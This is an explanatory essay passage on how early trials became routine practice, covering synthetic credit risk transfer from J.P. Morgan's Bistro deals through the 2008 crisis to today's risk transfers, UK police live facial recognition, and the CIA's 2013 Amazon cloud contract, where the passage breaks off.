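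In 1997, J.P. Morgan completed two deals called Bistro, short for Broad Index Secured Trust Offering, each covering about $10 billion of credit risk. In a Bistro deal, the bank buys protection on a whole portfolio from a company created for the purpose. That company sells notes to investors, puts their cash into US Treasury securities and pledges these to the bank. If enough borrowers default, the bank draws on the Treasuries and the investors lose their money.

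The investors covered only a thin layer of losses, which made the deal much cheaper than selling the entire risk. J.P. Morgan kept the top 85%, called the "super senior" part. It would lose money on that part only after losses had used up the layers below, and in theory the value at risk was zero.

The safety of the super senior part depended on how correlated defaults were, and the OCC had found that data on this was missing. Suppose a portfolio contains 100 loans of $50 million each, and each has a 1% chance of defaulting and losing half its value. Investors cover the first $400 million of losses, so the bank loses nothing unless at least 17 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

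Now suppose the 1% is an average. There is a one-in-fifty chance of a deep recession during the deal. Each loan's default risk would be 20% in that recession and about 0.6% otherwise. The recession would bring about an 80% chance that 17 or more borrowers default, so the bank's overall chance of a loss is about 1.6%. A few years of economic growth would produce almost the same default record in both cases.

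Bistro fits the definition of a pilot only loosely. J.P. Morgan used the method on its own loans before it arranged such deals for clients, but it did not present the first two deals as a trial or wait for a review. Bistro was also not the only early synthetic deal. In the first one from 1997 that the OCC later described, a bank hedged an entire portfolio, so that deal can't have been Bistro. Other banks, including Bankers Trust and Goldman Sachs, were also developing credit derivatives, so some of the later spread was probably parallel invention.

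### How $400 million became $73.6 million

In November 1999, the OCC and the Federal Reserve explained how much capital a bank needed after a deal of this kind. In their example, a bank had $5 billion of corporate loans, and a company created for the deal had sold $400 million of notes. The bank needed capital equal to 8% of its loans, after multiplying each loan by a "risk weight". The weight was 100% for ordinary corporate loans and zero for the part backed by Treasuries. If the bank met strict conditions, the weight for the $4.6 billion it retained was only 20%.

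| Situation | Calculation | Capital required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | $5,000m × 100% × 8% | $400m |
| Notes sold, conditions not met | $4,600m × 100% × 8% | $368m |
| Notes sold, conditions met | $4,600m × 20% × 8% | $73.6m |

The deal saved the bank $326.4 million in capital. Only $32 million of this came from the protection that investors had paid for. The other $294.4 million, about 90% of the saving, depended on the regulators' judgement that the part the bank kept was almost free of risk.

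The regulators reasoned that, for loans to strong companies, 8% could be more capital than a bank would sensibly set aside. They also required evidence that the bank had transferred virtually all the credit risk, a top rating for the most senior notes, tough stress tests and public disclosure. Officials would decide case by case and could raise the requirement if the loans deteriorated. Because the loans stayed on the balance sheet, the deal did not relax the leverage ratio, a separate limit that compares a bank's capital with its assets regardless of their risk.

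Even so, a rival with similar loans would have found the saving hard to ignore. Suppose shareholders expect 10% a year on the capital they provide, and the protection costs $10 million a year. Without a deal, the $5 billion portfolio has to earn $40 million for shareholders. With one, it has to earn about $7.4 million for shareholders and $10 million for the protection, or about $17.4 million in all. The bank can therefore charge borrowers about 0.45 percentage points less and still give shareholders their 10%. That is a big discount for a strong company that already borrows cheaply. A rival that refused to do such deals because it distrusted the super senior calculation would lose customers immediately to avoid a loss that might be decades away.

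This pressure resembles the pressure on the ten hypothetical banks. Congress appointed the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the 2008 crisis, and the commission's *Securitization and Derivatives* supports this explanation by naming the capital advantage as one reason derivatives grew rapidly. The capital advantage can't explain everything, since J.P. Morgan completed its first deals two years before the 1999 guidance.

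The Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998 also appeared to show that the credit default swap market could survive a crisis, which many people had doubted in 1996. Ordinary bond and loan markets seized up while the swap desks kept trading, and Whittall reports that bankers came to regard this as a seminal moment. It was good evidence that traders could use swaps to hedge a country's or a company's debt during a panic, but it provided little information about the retained super senior part of a large portfolio.

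### From company loans to mortgages

Once J.P. Morgan began arranging such deals for clients, it built a model of how defaults coincide so that it could value each layer. According to Euromoney, the bank's team then used the model to design deals for investors who wanted to take on credit risk, although the original purpose had been to shed it. The business, which had been small and made to order, grew into large-scale production.

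Banks also applied the layering to mortgages, including subprime loans to borrowers with poor credit. They bundled mortgage securities into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, whose senior layers were supposed to be very safe. In their models, the banks assumed that sound loans elsewhere would offset losses in one region. The FCIC found that borrowers instead defaulted in large numbers across the country, as in the recession case above. The models relied on limited historical data and provided little information about a nationwide fall in house prices.

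The firms that lost the most had trusted these calculations enough to keep the risk. They included Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which arranged CDOs, and AIG, Ambac and MBIA, which guaranteed them. J.P. Morgan's original deals had covered loans to large companies, and the 1999 guidance based the low risk weight on the high quality of the loans, so neither provided any evidence about subprime mortgages.

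### A law that freed the sellers

Bank supervisors had attached conditions to the capital relief for banks that bought protection, but the firms that sold it faced far fewer conditions. In May 1998, Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed to re-examine how her agency regulated privately negotiated derivatives. On the same day, Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt publicly denounced the proposal, saying it would increase doubts about whether existing contracts were legally valid. Greenspan argued that professionals dealing privately with one another did not need this kind of regulation.

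That September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to organise a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions that regulators and its main trading partners had not known about. A few weeks later, Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from acting. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 freed most privately negotiated derivatives from oversight by either commission, though the Securities and Exchange Commission kept some powers against fraud. Rubin later told the FCIC that he had agreed with Born, but that the industry's opposition was too strong to overcome.

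In 2000, New York's insurance regulator also decided that a swap was not insurance if the buyer did not own the debt it covered. Unlike insurers, sellers of swaps did not have to set money aside for future claims. Whittall thinks that treating swaps as insurance would have halted the market.

According to *The reform of European credit default swap market*, the market then grew from $632 billion outstanding in the first half of 2001 to $8.4 trillion in the second half of 2004 and more than $62 trillion in the second half of 2007. In *The credit default swap market*, Aldasoro and Ehlers (2018), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), put the peak at $61.2 trillion. By either figure, the market grew almost a hundredfold in under seven years.

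The new law was one of several causes. Until the industry agreed on standard terms, traders faxed each other twelve-page documents and managed two or three trades a day. Hedge funds liked swaps because selling protection on a company's bonds required much less cash than buying the bonds. Primus Guaranty persuaded most banks to accept its protection without collateral, and other firms soon followed.

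These totals are face values, known as notional amounts, and are much larger than the money at risk, because many contracts cancel each other out and defaulted debt usually keeps some value. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, sellers of protection on its bonds had to pay $5.2 billion, or 7.2% of the notional amount, according to *Credit Default Swaps and Regulatory Reform*, published in 2009 by the Mercatus Center, an American free-market research centre.

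### AIG

AIG took on about half a trillion dollars of credit risk through swaps and similar contracts, without posting collateral at the outset or making any other provision for losses. The contracts required it to give customers cash or other collateral if the insured securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, and this requirement caused its trouble well before most of the debt defaulted. A firm that has insured $10 billion of securities on such terms may have to find $3 billion immediately if their market price falls by 30%, even if every borrower is still paying.

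By the autumn of 2008, AIG owed about $32 billion in collateral that it could not provide, and the government rescued it with $85 billion. AIG's customers had bought protection on mortgages from a company that was likely to fail when mortgages did, the danger the OCC had described twelve years earlier. AIG was also losing heavily on its investments, mainly through a business that lent out securities, and the FCIC quotes an official who listed those losses alongside the swaps in August 2008.

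AIG, the most important seller of insurance on subprime CDOs, had already started to cut back when house prices peaked. Its withdrawal was an early warning and might have ended the business, since AIG bore so much of the super senior risk. But the firms that depended on selling new CDOs carried on, and the FCIC reports that Wall Street firms began to keep a significant share of that risk themselves.

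### How much of the crisis came from swaps?

The FCIC majority concluded that the collapse of the housing bubble set off the losses and that derivatives such as synthetic securities magnified them. Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey, Commissioner*, wrote for dissenters who rejected every single-cause explanation, including the one that blames unregulated derivatives. The libertarian Cato Institute attributes the losses mostly to ordinary borrowing and to mortgage investments that were not derivatives. It considers AIG the one significant exception, but finds that swaps caused only part of the damage there.

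The Mercatus Center adds that swaps on mortgage and other asset-backed securities made up about $1 trillion of a market then estimated at $26 trillion. Swaps on ordinary companies mostly worked as intended, and buyers generally received what they were owed. The Center also argues that the government would have had to help AIG's customers even if AIG had never sold swaps, because they would have borne the mortgage losses directly.

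This argument is strong about the size of the losses. Every dollar the seller of a swap loses goes to the buyer, so a swap cannot increase the loss on the underlying mortgage. But it can move the loss to a firm that cannot pay. Swaps also let investors bet on mortgage securities they did not own, so one bad mortgage could trigger payments between many firms. Because the contracts were private, nobody could quickly tell who would be hurt if AIG failed. The FCIC majority blamed part of the panic on such hidden positions and on the complex connections between large firms.

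Bad mortgage lending and heavy borrowing therefore probably caused most of the losses, while swaps helped determine who bore them and how fast the panic spread. Swaps also let banks lend more with the same capital, but none of these accounts measures how much of the borrowing before 2008 resulted from this. Bill Winters, who built J.P. Morgan's swap trading business in London, told Whittall that the world was probably better off with credit default swaps, but that their extension to subprime mortgages made it "a close call".

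### What changed after 2008

By the end of 2017, the market had shrunk by 85%, from $61.2 trillion to $9.4 trillion. This overstates the retreat from credit derivatives, because many of the contracts offset each other and were cancelled. Suppose bank A has sold protection on $100 million of debt to bank B, B has sold the same protection to C, and C to A. If the three banks cancel all the contracts, the total outstanding falls by $300 million and nobody's risk changes. Aldasoro and Ehlers found that such cancellations explained much of the fall around the crisis, and that clearing houses later had a similar effect. Trading declined much less.

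The more important change was that many swaps now go through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties so that each deals with it instead of the other. The clearing house collects collateral from both sides at the start and more as prices move, which makes it very difficult to build up a position like AIG's. The United States and the European Union made clearing compulsory for swaps on standard indices of many borrowers. The share of contracts held with clearing houses rose from 17% in mid-2011 to 55% at the end of 2017. It was 70.2% at the end of 2025, according to *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) by ISDA, the industry's trade association. Because these figures count some trades twice, the true share could be as low as about 38% for 2017 and 54% for 2025.

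Banks could have arranged central clearing earlier. Winters says that some trading desks knew their counterparties might fail but did not charge for the risk, because doing so would have reduced profits. Central clearing would also have made prices more visible and trading less profitable. It took a crisis and a legal requirement to make it widespread. One drawback is that a few clearing houses now handle most cleared trades.

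Some of the most harmful business did end. Sales of new synthetic securities based on subprime mortgages collapsed, and the specialist bond insurers retreated from the market. The OCC has rescinded the 1999 guidance, and European law now forbids using swaps simply to bet against a government's debt. Around 2013, a senior banker at Credit Suisse predicted that standard contracts traded on exchanges would almost entirely replace privately traded swaps within a few years.

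That prediction was wrong. Trading reached a record $41.8 trillion in 2025, 93.3% of it in indices (Bulusu, 2026, *CDS trading hits record $41.8 trillion in 2025*). The amount outstanding rose by 21.7% that year to $11.0 trillion, although ISDA notes that a wider survey and a weaker dollar inflated the increase. After seeing very public evidence of harm, users dropped subprime deals but continued to hedge the debt of companies and countries. This suggests that they found the basic contract useful, and that its worst uses could be reversed without abolishing it.

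### Bistro's successors

Banks have also returned to deals much like Bistro, now usually called synthetic or significant risk transfers. The BIS's *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* explains that the loans stay on the bank's balance sheet while investors take on part of the credit risk through a derivative or a guarantee. In 2025, banks bought €30 billion of protection on €378 billion of loans, 20% more than the year before, according to *Global SRT Market Overview 2025*, a survey by IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers. The protection amounted to 7.9% of the loans, almost the same as the 8% in the regulators' 1999 example.

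An investor cited in Bloomberg's *SRT Sales Hit Record Pace as Banks Expand Use to Hedge Risks* (2026) estimated that sales rose from $29 billion in 2024 to $41 billion in 2025. The part that banks keep, today's counterpart of super senior, had passed $670 billion by late 2025 (Bloomberg, *Wall Street's Hot Trade Is Booming as SRT Issuance Surges*, 2025). Buttle's *Securitisation exposures surge 80% at European banks as risk density falls* (2026) reports that European banks' synthetic positions more than doubled in four years.

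The new deals are safer than those of 2007 in several ways. Loans to companies, large and small, made up over 70% of the total in 2025, while residential mortgages and other retail loans made up 13%. Most investors provide cash collateral at the start, so the bank does not have to rely on their promise to pay. *Recycling Risk*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues, 2025), concludes that stricter capital rules and the market's modest size have contained the risks to financial stability for now.

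The deals are also beginning to spread to other loans and sellers. Project finance, commercial property and other specialised lending grew from 2% of the total in 2024 to 10% in 2025. Insurers took on about €4.7 billion of risk in 2025, up from €2.7 billion. They usually promise to pay later instead of providing cash, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that the Bank of England is concerned because a bank would be relying on insurers to honour those promises in a crisis. At the end of 2025, insurers were covering €10.9 billion in total, far less than AIG's half a trillion dollars.

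Two findings from the European Central Bank suggest that the protection may be weaker than it looks. *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?* (Osberghaus and Schepens, 2026) compares banks that lend to the same company. After a bank transferred part of its risk, it monitored the company less than the other lenders did, and the more risk it transferred, the more its monitoring fell. Banks were also more likely to sell the risk to investors they already lent to. If such an investor fails, the bank may lose both the loan and some of its protection. The BIS (2026) warns that information about these deals is so limited and scattered that risks could build up undetected.

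These deals expire, and the bank then has to find new investors or hold more capital. In the 1999 example, the bank would need another $326.4 million of capital if nobody renewed the protection on its $5 billion portfolio, though today's rules differ. In good times, it could probably raise the money or let some loans be repaid without replacing them. In a recession, investors might withdraw from many banks at once, just as capital became scarce. A bank that had used the freed capital to make new loans might then have to cut its lending sharply. Euro area banks now depend on investors outside the banking system for protection on about €630 billion of loans, and in November 2026 the European Central Bank warned that this reliance could threaten financial stability, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market*.

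## How did police trials of live facial recognition become routine use?

London's main police force held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, and by June 2026 at least fourteen forces in England and Wales had used the technology. Police forces don't face the competition that banks did, where refusing to copy Bistro meant risking the loss of customers. Instead, court rulings and central government money seem to have driven much of the spread.

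Live facial recognition compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. The software turns each face into a numerical template and scores its similarity, from 0 to 1, to every template on the watchlist. If a score is above a chosen threshold, the software alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

### Two kinds of error

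A false positive is an alert for someone who isn't the person in the photograph. A false negative is a failure to alert when someone on the watchlist walks past. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. According to POST, the British Parliament's research office, some police systems use a threshold of 0.6.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested one widely used system at that threshold in 2023. The system falsely matched one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 photographs on the watchlist, and one in 60,000 with 1,000 photographs. Both results amount to one false match per 60 million comparisons, so a watchlist ten times as long produces ten times as many false matches.

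Even a low rate can make most alerts wrong, because wanted people are rare. Suppose 60,000 shoppers pass a camera with the longer watchlist, and five of them are on it. The system falsely matches about ten people. If it recognises 80% of those on the watchlist, it also produces four correct alerts. Fewer than 0.02% of the shoppers trigger a false alert, but ten of the fourteen alerts are wrong. In general,

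false alerts per correct alert ≈ f / (h × w)

where f is the false-positive rate, h the share of listed people the system recognises, and w the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Here the answer is 2.5. If fifty of the shoppers were on the watchlist, the same software would produce forty correct alerts and ten false ones. The reliability of an alert therefore depends on where the police put the camera as well as on the software.

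### Ten trials in London

The Metropolitan Police held its ten trials at places such as the Notting Hill Carnival and a shopping centre in Stratford, using software from the Japanese company NEC. Officers looked for people who were actually wanted, and arrested some of those they found. In their 2025 paper *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, Yeung and Li compared these trials with others in South Wales, Berlin and Nice. They doubt that London's should be called "trials", because people who triggered an alert faced real consequences.

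The Met described its June 2018 trial in Stratford as a way to find violent criminals, but the trial led to no arrests (Dearden, 2018, *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*). Across all ten trials, officers stopped 27 people, ten of them correctly matched, and made nine arrests. Most of the arrests came after the Met had greatly enlarged its watchlists, which ranged from 42 to 2,401 people.

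Fussey and Murray (2019), a sociologist and a legal scholar, give different numbers in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* because they observed only the last six trials.

| | All ten trials | Last six trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People stopped | 27 | 22 |
| Correct matches | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong matches | 17 | 14 |
| Share of stops that were wrong | 63% | 64% |

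If both counts define a stop in the same way, the first four trials added five stops, two of them correct. Fussey and Murray also calculated a lower success rate, based on all 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. Eight of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were verifiably correct. The 17 wrong stops across the ten trials amount to about one for every 1,070 of the roughly 18,260 faces scanned. These figures are all compatible, and supporters and critics can choose which to cite.

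The main disagreement was about what the trials had established. In a 2020 evaluation commissioned by the Met, the National Physical Laboratory concluded that the technology would be "an effective policing tool" and make London safer. Fussey and Murray took no position on the technology in general. They found that the Met had concentrated on technical performance and had no clear plan for finding out whether the cameras helped the police. They also thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

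Fussey and Murray's criticism is better supported. Because the trials used real suspects, the Laboratory could not measure false negatives, the people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. Yeung and Li add that the Laboratory compared the cameras favourably with police manhunts without counting the cost of the equipment. Many more officers than usual were also waiting nearby to make stops. In Stratford, the police set up the cameras at the shopping centre although, according to their own intelligence, most offences happened some distance away.

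The trials also caused harm that is not counted in arrest figures. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old black boy in school uniform after a false alert. In Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face to avoid the cameras.

In January 2020, the Met announced that it would use live facial recognition permanently. Yeung and Li note that the Met did not refer to any findings from the trials in its announcement. That year, 87.5% of the alerts were false, according to the South East Londoner, a local news site. By 2025 the share had fallen to 0.56%. The Met therefore decided to adopt the technology before it reached the accuracy that the Met now cites to defend it.

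### How a defeat in court left the cameras running

South Wales Police carried out 69 trials between 2017 and 2020, at football matches, concerts, royal visits and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. The force said it wanted to learn whether the cameras helped to prevent crime. Evaluators from Cardiff University reported in 2018 that they could not measure any such effect. They found that poor photographs, including some from social media, made the system perform worse, and the force adjusted its watchlists in response.

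Ed Bridges, a privacy campaigner, challenged the trials, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its policy gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. In its data protection assessment, the force had wrongly assumed that scanning faces did not interfere with privacy. It had also failed in its duty to check for bias by race or sex, because it had relied on the supplier's unsupported assurance that the training data were diverse.

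A force could correct these faults and keep its cameras by writing a narrower policy, redoing the assessment and obtaining an independent test for bias, such as the one the National Physical Laboratory performed in 2023. The court accepted that the police's common-law powers were a sufficient legal basis, so forces did not need a new law. It declined to rule on whether police use of the technology was lawful in general, and forces continued to use it. Other forces could learn from the judgment what changes a court would expect, much as start-ups learn from a sandbox what a regulator will accept.

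Shaun Thompson, a community worker, brought the next major case after the Met's cameras mistook him for his brother. Officers had threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints (CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*). He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's 2024 policy still left officers too much discretion. In April 2026, the High Court disagreed and found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly (Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*).

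The judges ruled on the wording of a policy, not on whether the cameras reduce crime or are worth their cost. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants plan to appeal. But the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, drew a broader conclusion the same day, saying in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the question was no longer whether to use the technology but "why we would choose not to". That is close to a norm, because a force that doesn't use the technology would have to explain why.

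### Why Berlin did not install the cameras

Nice tested facial recognition for three days at its 2019 carnival, using software the supplier provided free. In one part of the trial, the watchlist contained eight volunteers. The city declared the trial a success, and officials announced plans for longer tests in real police operations. Even if the software had recognised all eight volunteers, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 31%, by the same calculation as for eight clean weeks.

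Berlin's trial was much more thorough. From August 2017 to July 2018, the German Federal Police and the national railway tested three companies' products at Südkreuz station, with 312 volunteers in the first phase and 201 in the second. The volunteers carried transmitters, so the testers knew when the system had failed to recognise one of them. The interior ministry called the trial a success and reported 80% accuracy. A later analysis cited by Yeung and Li put the true success rates between 12% and 65.8%. In January 2020, the month the Met adopted live facial recognition, the ministry decided to buy more ordinary cameras and not to install facial recognition immediately.

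An official declaration of success was therefore not enough to get the system adopted. One likely reason is that the Berlin trial produced no arrests, so the police had no captured offenders to show the public. No station had come to rely on the system either. The trial also measured false negatives. According to the later analysis, the system missed a third of the volunteers even in its best result, whereas nobody in London knew how many people the cameras had missed.

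The law probably mattered too. British police could move from trials to routine use under powers they already had. French officials could not hold large live trials because no law clearly allowed them. Germany's data protection commissioner approved the Berlin trial on the condition that the volunteers gave informed consent, which a permanent system could never obtain from every passenger.

Berlin was an imperfect model. Ordinary passengers walked through the test area, where signs told them how to avoid the cameras, and the volunteers did not know about all the data their transmitters recorded. Germany had also postponed the technology rather than banned it, because the Federal Police still saw potential value in it.

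### Yeung and Li's tests for a trial

Yeung and Li propose that a real-world trial should be epistemically, ethically and legally responsible. It is epistemically responsible if it can produce reliable knowledge, which requires its organisers to state in advance what they want to learn, what they will measure and what result would count as success. It is ethically responsible if the organisers protect the people it affects, normally by obtaining informed consent. It is legally responsible only if they assess its effect on people's rights beforehand and have the authority to hold it.

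They also distinguish functional performance from operational effectiveness. Functional performance is how well the software matches faces in real conditions, which the Berlin trial could measure. Operational effectiveness is whether the police catch more of the people they are looking for, and whether the public benefits. The London and South Wales trials were meant to study operational effectiveness but had no specified criteria for success. None of the four trials explicitly aimed to measure harm.

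Yeung and Li adapt a proposal by the statistician David Spiegelhalter to test algorithms in stages, as drugs are tested. The police would first test the software in a laboratory, then on volunteers, then in supervised operations, and would keep monitoring it after adoption. The consent requirement is hard to meet in the third stage, because the police can't ask a suspect's permission to look for him. Yeung and Li would allow such a trial only after a careful legal assessment and with safeguards.

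Yeung and Li fear that without such rules, police trials will become "show trials" that make a technology seem normal. London's adoption announcement supports this suspicion but doesn't prove that the Met had decided in advance, since the force may have believed the trials had answered its questions.

### From vans to lamp posts

In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras scanned more than three million faces, over 160 times as many as in all ten trials combined. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests that year. By April 2026, the Met had counted more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024.

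The technology has also spread outside London. *England* (2026), by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, reports that at least four forces used it for the first time in the six months before June 2026. The central government had promised ten camera vans to seven forces in 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to pay for another forty. Together, these would be enough for every force in England and Wales to have one. Bedfordshire has also lent its vans to Cambridgeshire. A force that receives a free van has less reason to ask whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

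Meanwhile, the Met was moving from vans to fixed cameras. It had planned to put them in the West End, London's main shopping and entertainment district, but scaled the plan back and tried them first in Croydon, in south London. According to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, a funding document for the original plan already suggested that the technology could become commonplace in city centres and transport hubs around England and Wales.

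The Croydon pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Halfway through, the Met was already publicising more than 100 arrests (IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*). Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that across the pilot's 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, officers made 173 arrests, and there was one false alert. It also reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier.

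The arrests are good evidence that the cameras can find wanted people at a well-chosen site, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime. One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months, or roughly 2% of the time. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and crime in an unusually bad area often falls without any intervention. It also chose Croydon because earlier deployments there had succeeded, so facial recognition may also have been in use during the previous year, which was used for comparison. Comparing Croydon with similar town centres, or switching the cameras on for randomly chosen weeks, would have given better evidence of their effect on crime.

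Statewatch reported in June that the Met had not published the full evaluation. The force said its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the pilot. In June, without waiting for that report, it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year (Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*). Oxford Street, Britain's busiest shopping street, was due to get permanent cameras in December (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)).

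*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 on a trial at London railway stations and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with only one false match but no arrests. At Croydon's rate of one arrest for every 2,700 people, the trial would have led to about 180. The sites and watchlists probably explain the difference, so Croydon's results are a poor guide to Oxford Street, where most passers-by are shoppers and tourists. Essex police also had a lower arrest rate than Croydon, with 117 arrests from 2.2 million faces scanned in 2024 and 2025, or one for every 19,000.

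### How accurate are the cameras now?

POST reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. In calendar year 2025, the Met counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces. The rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for a watchlist of 10,000 would have produced about 500 false alerts. Shorter watchlists and the Met's usual threshold of 0.64 would each explain part of the difference. But a higher threshold also produces more false negatives, which the Met's headline figures do not include.

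The Home Office reported no false alerts when it tried live facial recognition on travellers at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 (Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*). But the cameras scanned only about 7,500 faces. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false alert rate as high as one in 2,500 people, which would mean 1,200 false alerts among three million people.

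Eight of the ten people who triggered false alerts in the Met's 2024–25 figures were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Even with so few cases, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 40% of the people scanned had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black only about 1% of the time. The Met says independent testing found its system balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds it uses. Such a system could still produce this pattern, because software tends to confuse people who look alike. If a watchlist contains many black faces, black passers-by are more likely to resemble someone on it.

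### The case for the cameras, and what the public thinks

More than 1,400 of the people arrested since the start of 2024 have been charged or cautioned, and over 100 of those arrested were sex offenders. One woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted for more than twenty years. The Met says that no false alert has led to an arrest, that it marks the cameras with signs, and that it deletes each watchlist after use. If the cameras find dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss, a force that refuses to use the cameras leaves the public less safe.

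It is unknown how many of the others the police would have found anyway. Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. Fewer than half of the Met's 2,067 correct alerts led to an arrest, which is consistent with this objection. Some of the remaining alerts were for people under court restrictions, whom the police say they want to check.

The Met says about 80% of Londoners support its use of live facial recognition. In August 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported polling in which a majority raised concerns, including errors, racial bias and privacy. Both findings can be true, because a person can want the police to catch rapists with the cameras and also worry about who else is on the watchlist.

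Watchlists could expand over time, a harm that would not show up in a six-month pilot. Yeung and Li cite the French national DNA database, which began with people convicted of extremely serious crimes and had grown to nearly three million profiles by 2018. In May 2026, the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, and it is also testing handheld devices.

### Could the police still stop?

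A British force could stop using its facial recognition vans tomorrow and find suspects by other means, because it has kept its detectives and patrols. Its dependence is low compared with that of the invented banks, which dismissed their loan officers. Fixed cameras make stopping slightly harder. The larger obstacle is political, since a chief constable who gave up the cameras would have to answer for every wanted offender who later walked through the town centre and committed a crime.

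Parliament has not yet passed a law specifically on live facial recognition. The government has announced a Police Reform Bill that would specify when the police may use facial recognition and create a single regulator. The human rights organisation Liberty wants the Met to pause its use of the technology until the law is in place (Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Rowley has asked Parliament to enable such technologies rather than "over-regulate" them. By the time Parliament votes, most of the country's forces may have the equipment, which makes conditions on its use more likely than a ban.

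Several American cities acted earlier. San Francisco banned its police and other agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. These bans also covered searches of recorded images, which American police use far more than live scanning. But New Orleans, which banned the technology in 2020, let its police use it again for violent crimes in 2022, and Virginia replaced its 2021 near-ban on local police use with a set of conditions a year later. A ban can therefore be as easy to reverse as a pilot, particularly when crime rises and the police can point to cases the technology might have solved.

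Some companies held back too. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Amazon paused police use of its product for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. These decisions did not affect the British trials, because the police in London and South Wales both bought their software from NEC.

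## How did cloud computing become the default for sensitive work?

In February 2013, the CIA gave Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a contract worth up to $600 million. The CIA didn't call this a trial, unlike the London police, who used that word for their first deployments of facial recognition. Cloud computing means renting processing power and storage on a supplier's machines instead of owning them. Many organisations with secrets to protect were still wary of it then, but government departments, banks and arms manufacturers now rely on it.

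### A purchase, not a pilot

The CIA chose Amazon through an ordinary competition. It asked for bids in June 2012, received five, and ended up comparing Amazon with IBM. It calculated that Amazon would cost $148.1 million over the first five years and IBM $93.9 million, but thought Amazon's technical solution was worth the difference. IBM complained to the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts and upheld part of the complaint in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013). Amazon then sued, and in October 2013 a federal judge let the contract stand, finding in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013) that IBM had never had a chance of winning.

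The contract covered the whole intelligence community and could run for ten years. The CIA could decline to extend it after five years and again after eight, but the contract had no limited first phase whose results would decide whether the rest went ahead. The official who picked Amazon cited as a strength that its approach would "increase the likelihood of adoption". This was not a pilot by the definition used here, because the host had already decided to adopt.

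Two terms of the competition limited what other buyers could learn from it. The CIA graded security as pass or fail, and both finalists passed, so its choice was no evidence that Amazon was more secure than IBM. The winner also had to install a copy of its public cloud on government premises. *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013) says this departed from Amazon's standard practice, and that AWS executives had argued that such "private clouds" were not authentic cloud services. A bank that rented space on Amazon's shared machines was buying something different from what the CIA had bought.

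### Who followed the CIA?

Andy Jassy, who ran AWS at the time, told Fortune that news of the CIA's use of Amazon's cloud helped security-conscious companies justify following (Darrow, 2015, *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud*). He said they reasoned that if Amazon's security and performance satisfied the CIA, it was "probably good enough for us". Jassy had a commercial interest in this account because it helped him sell AWS's services.

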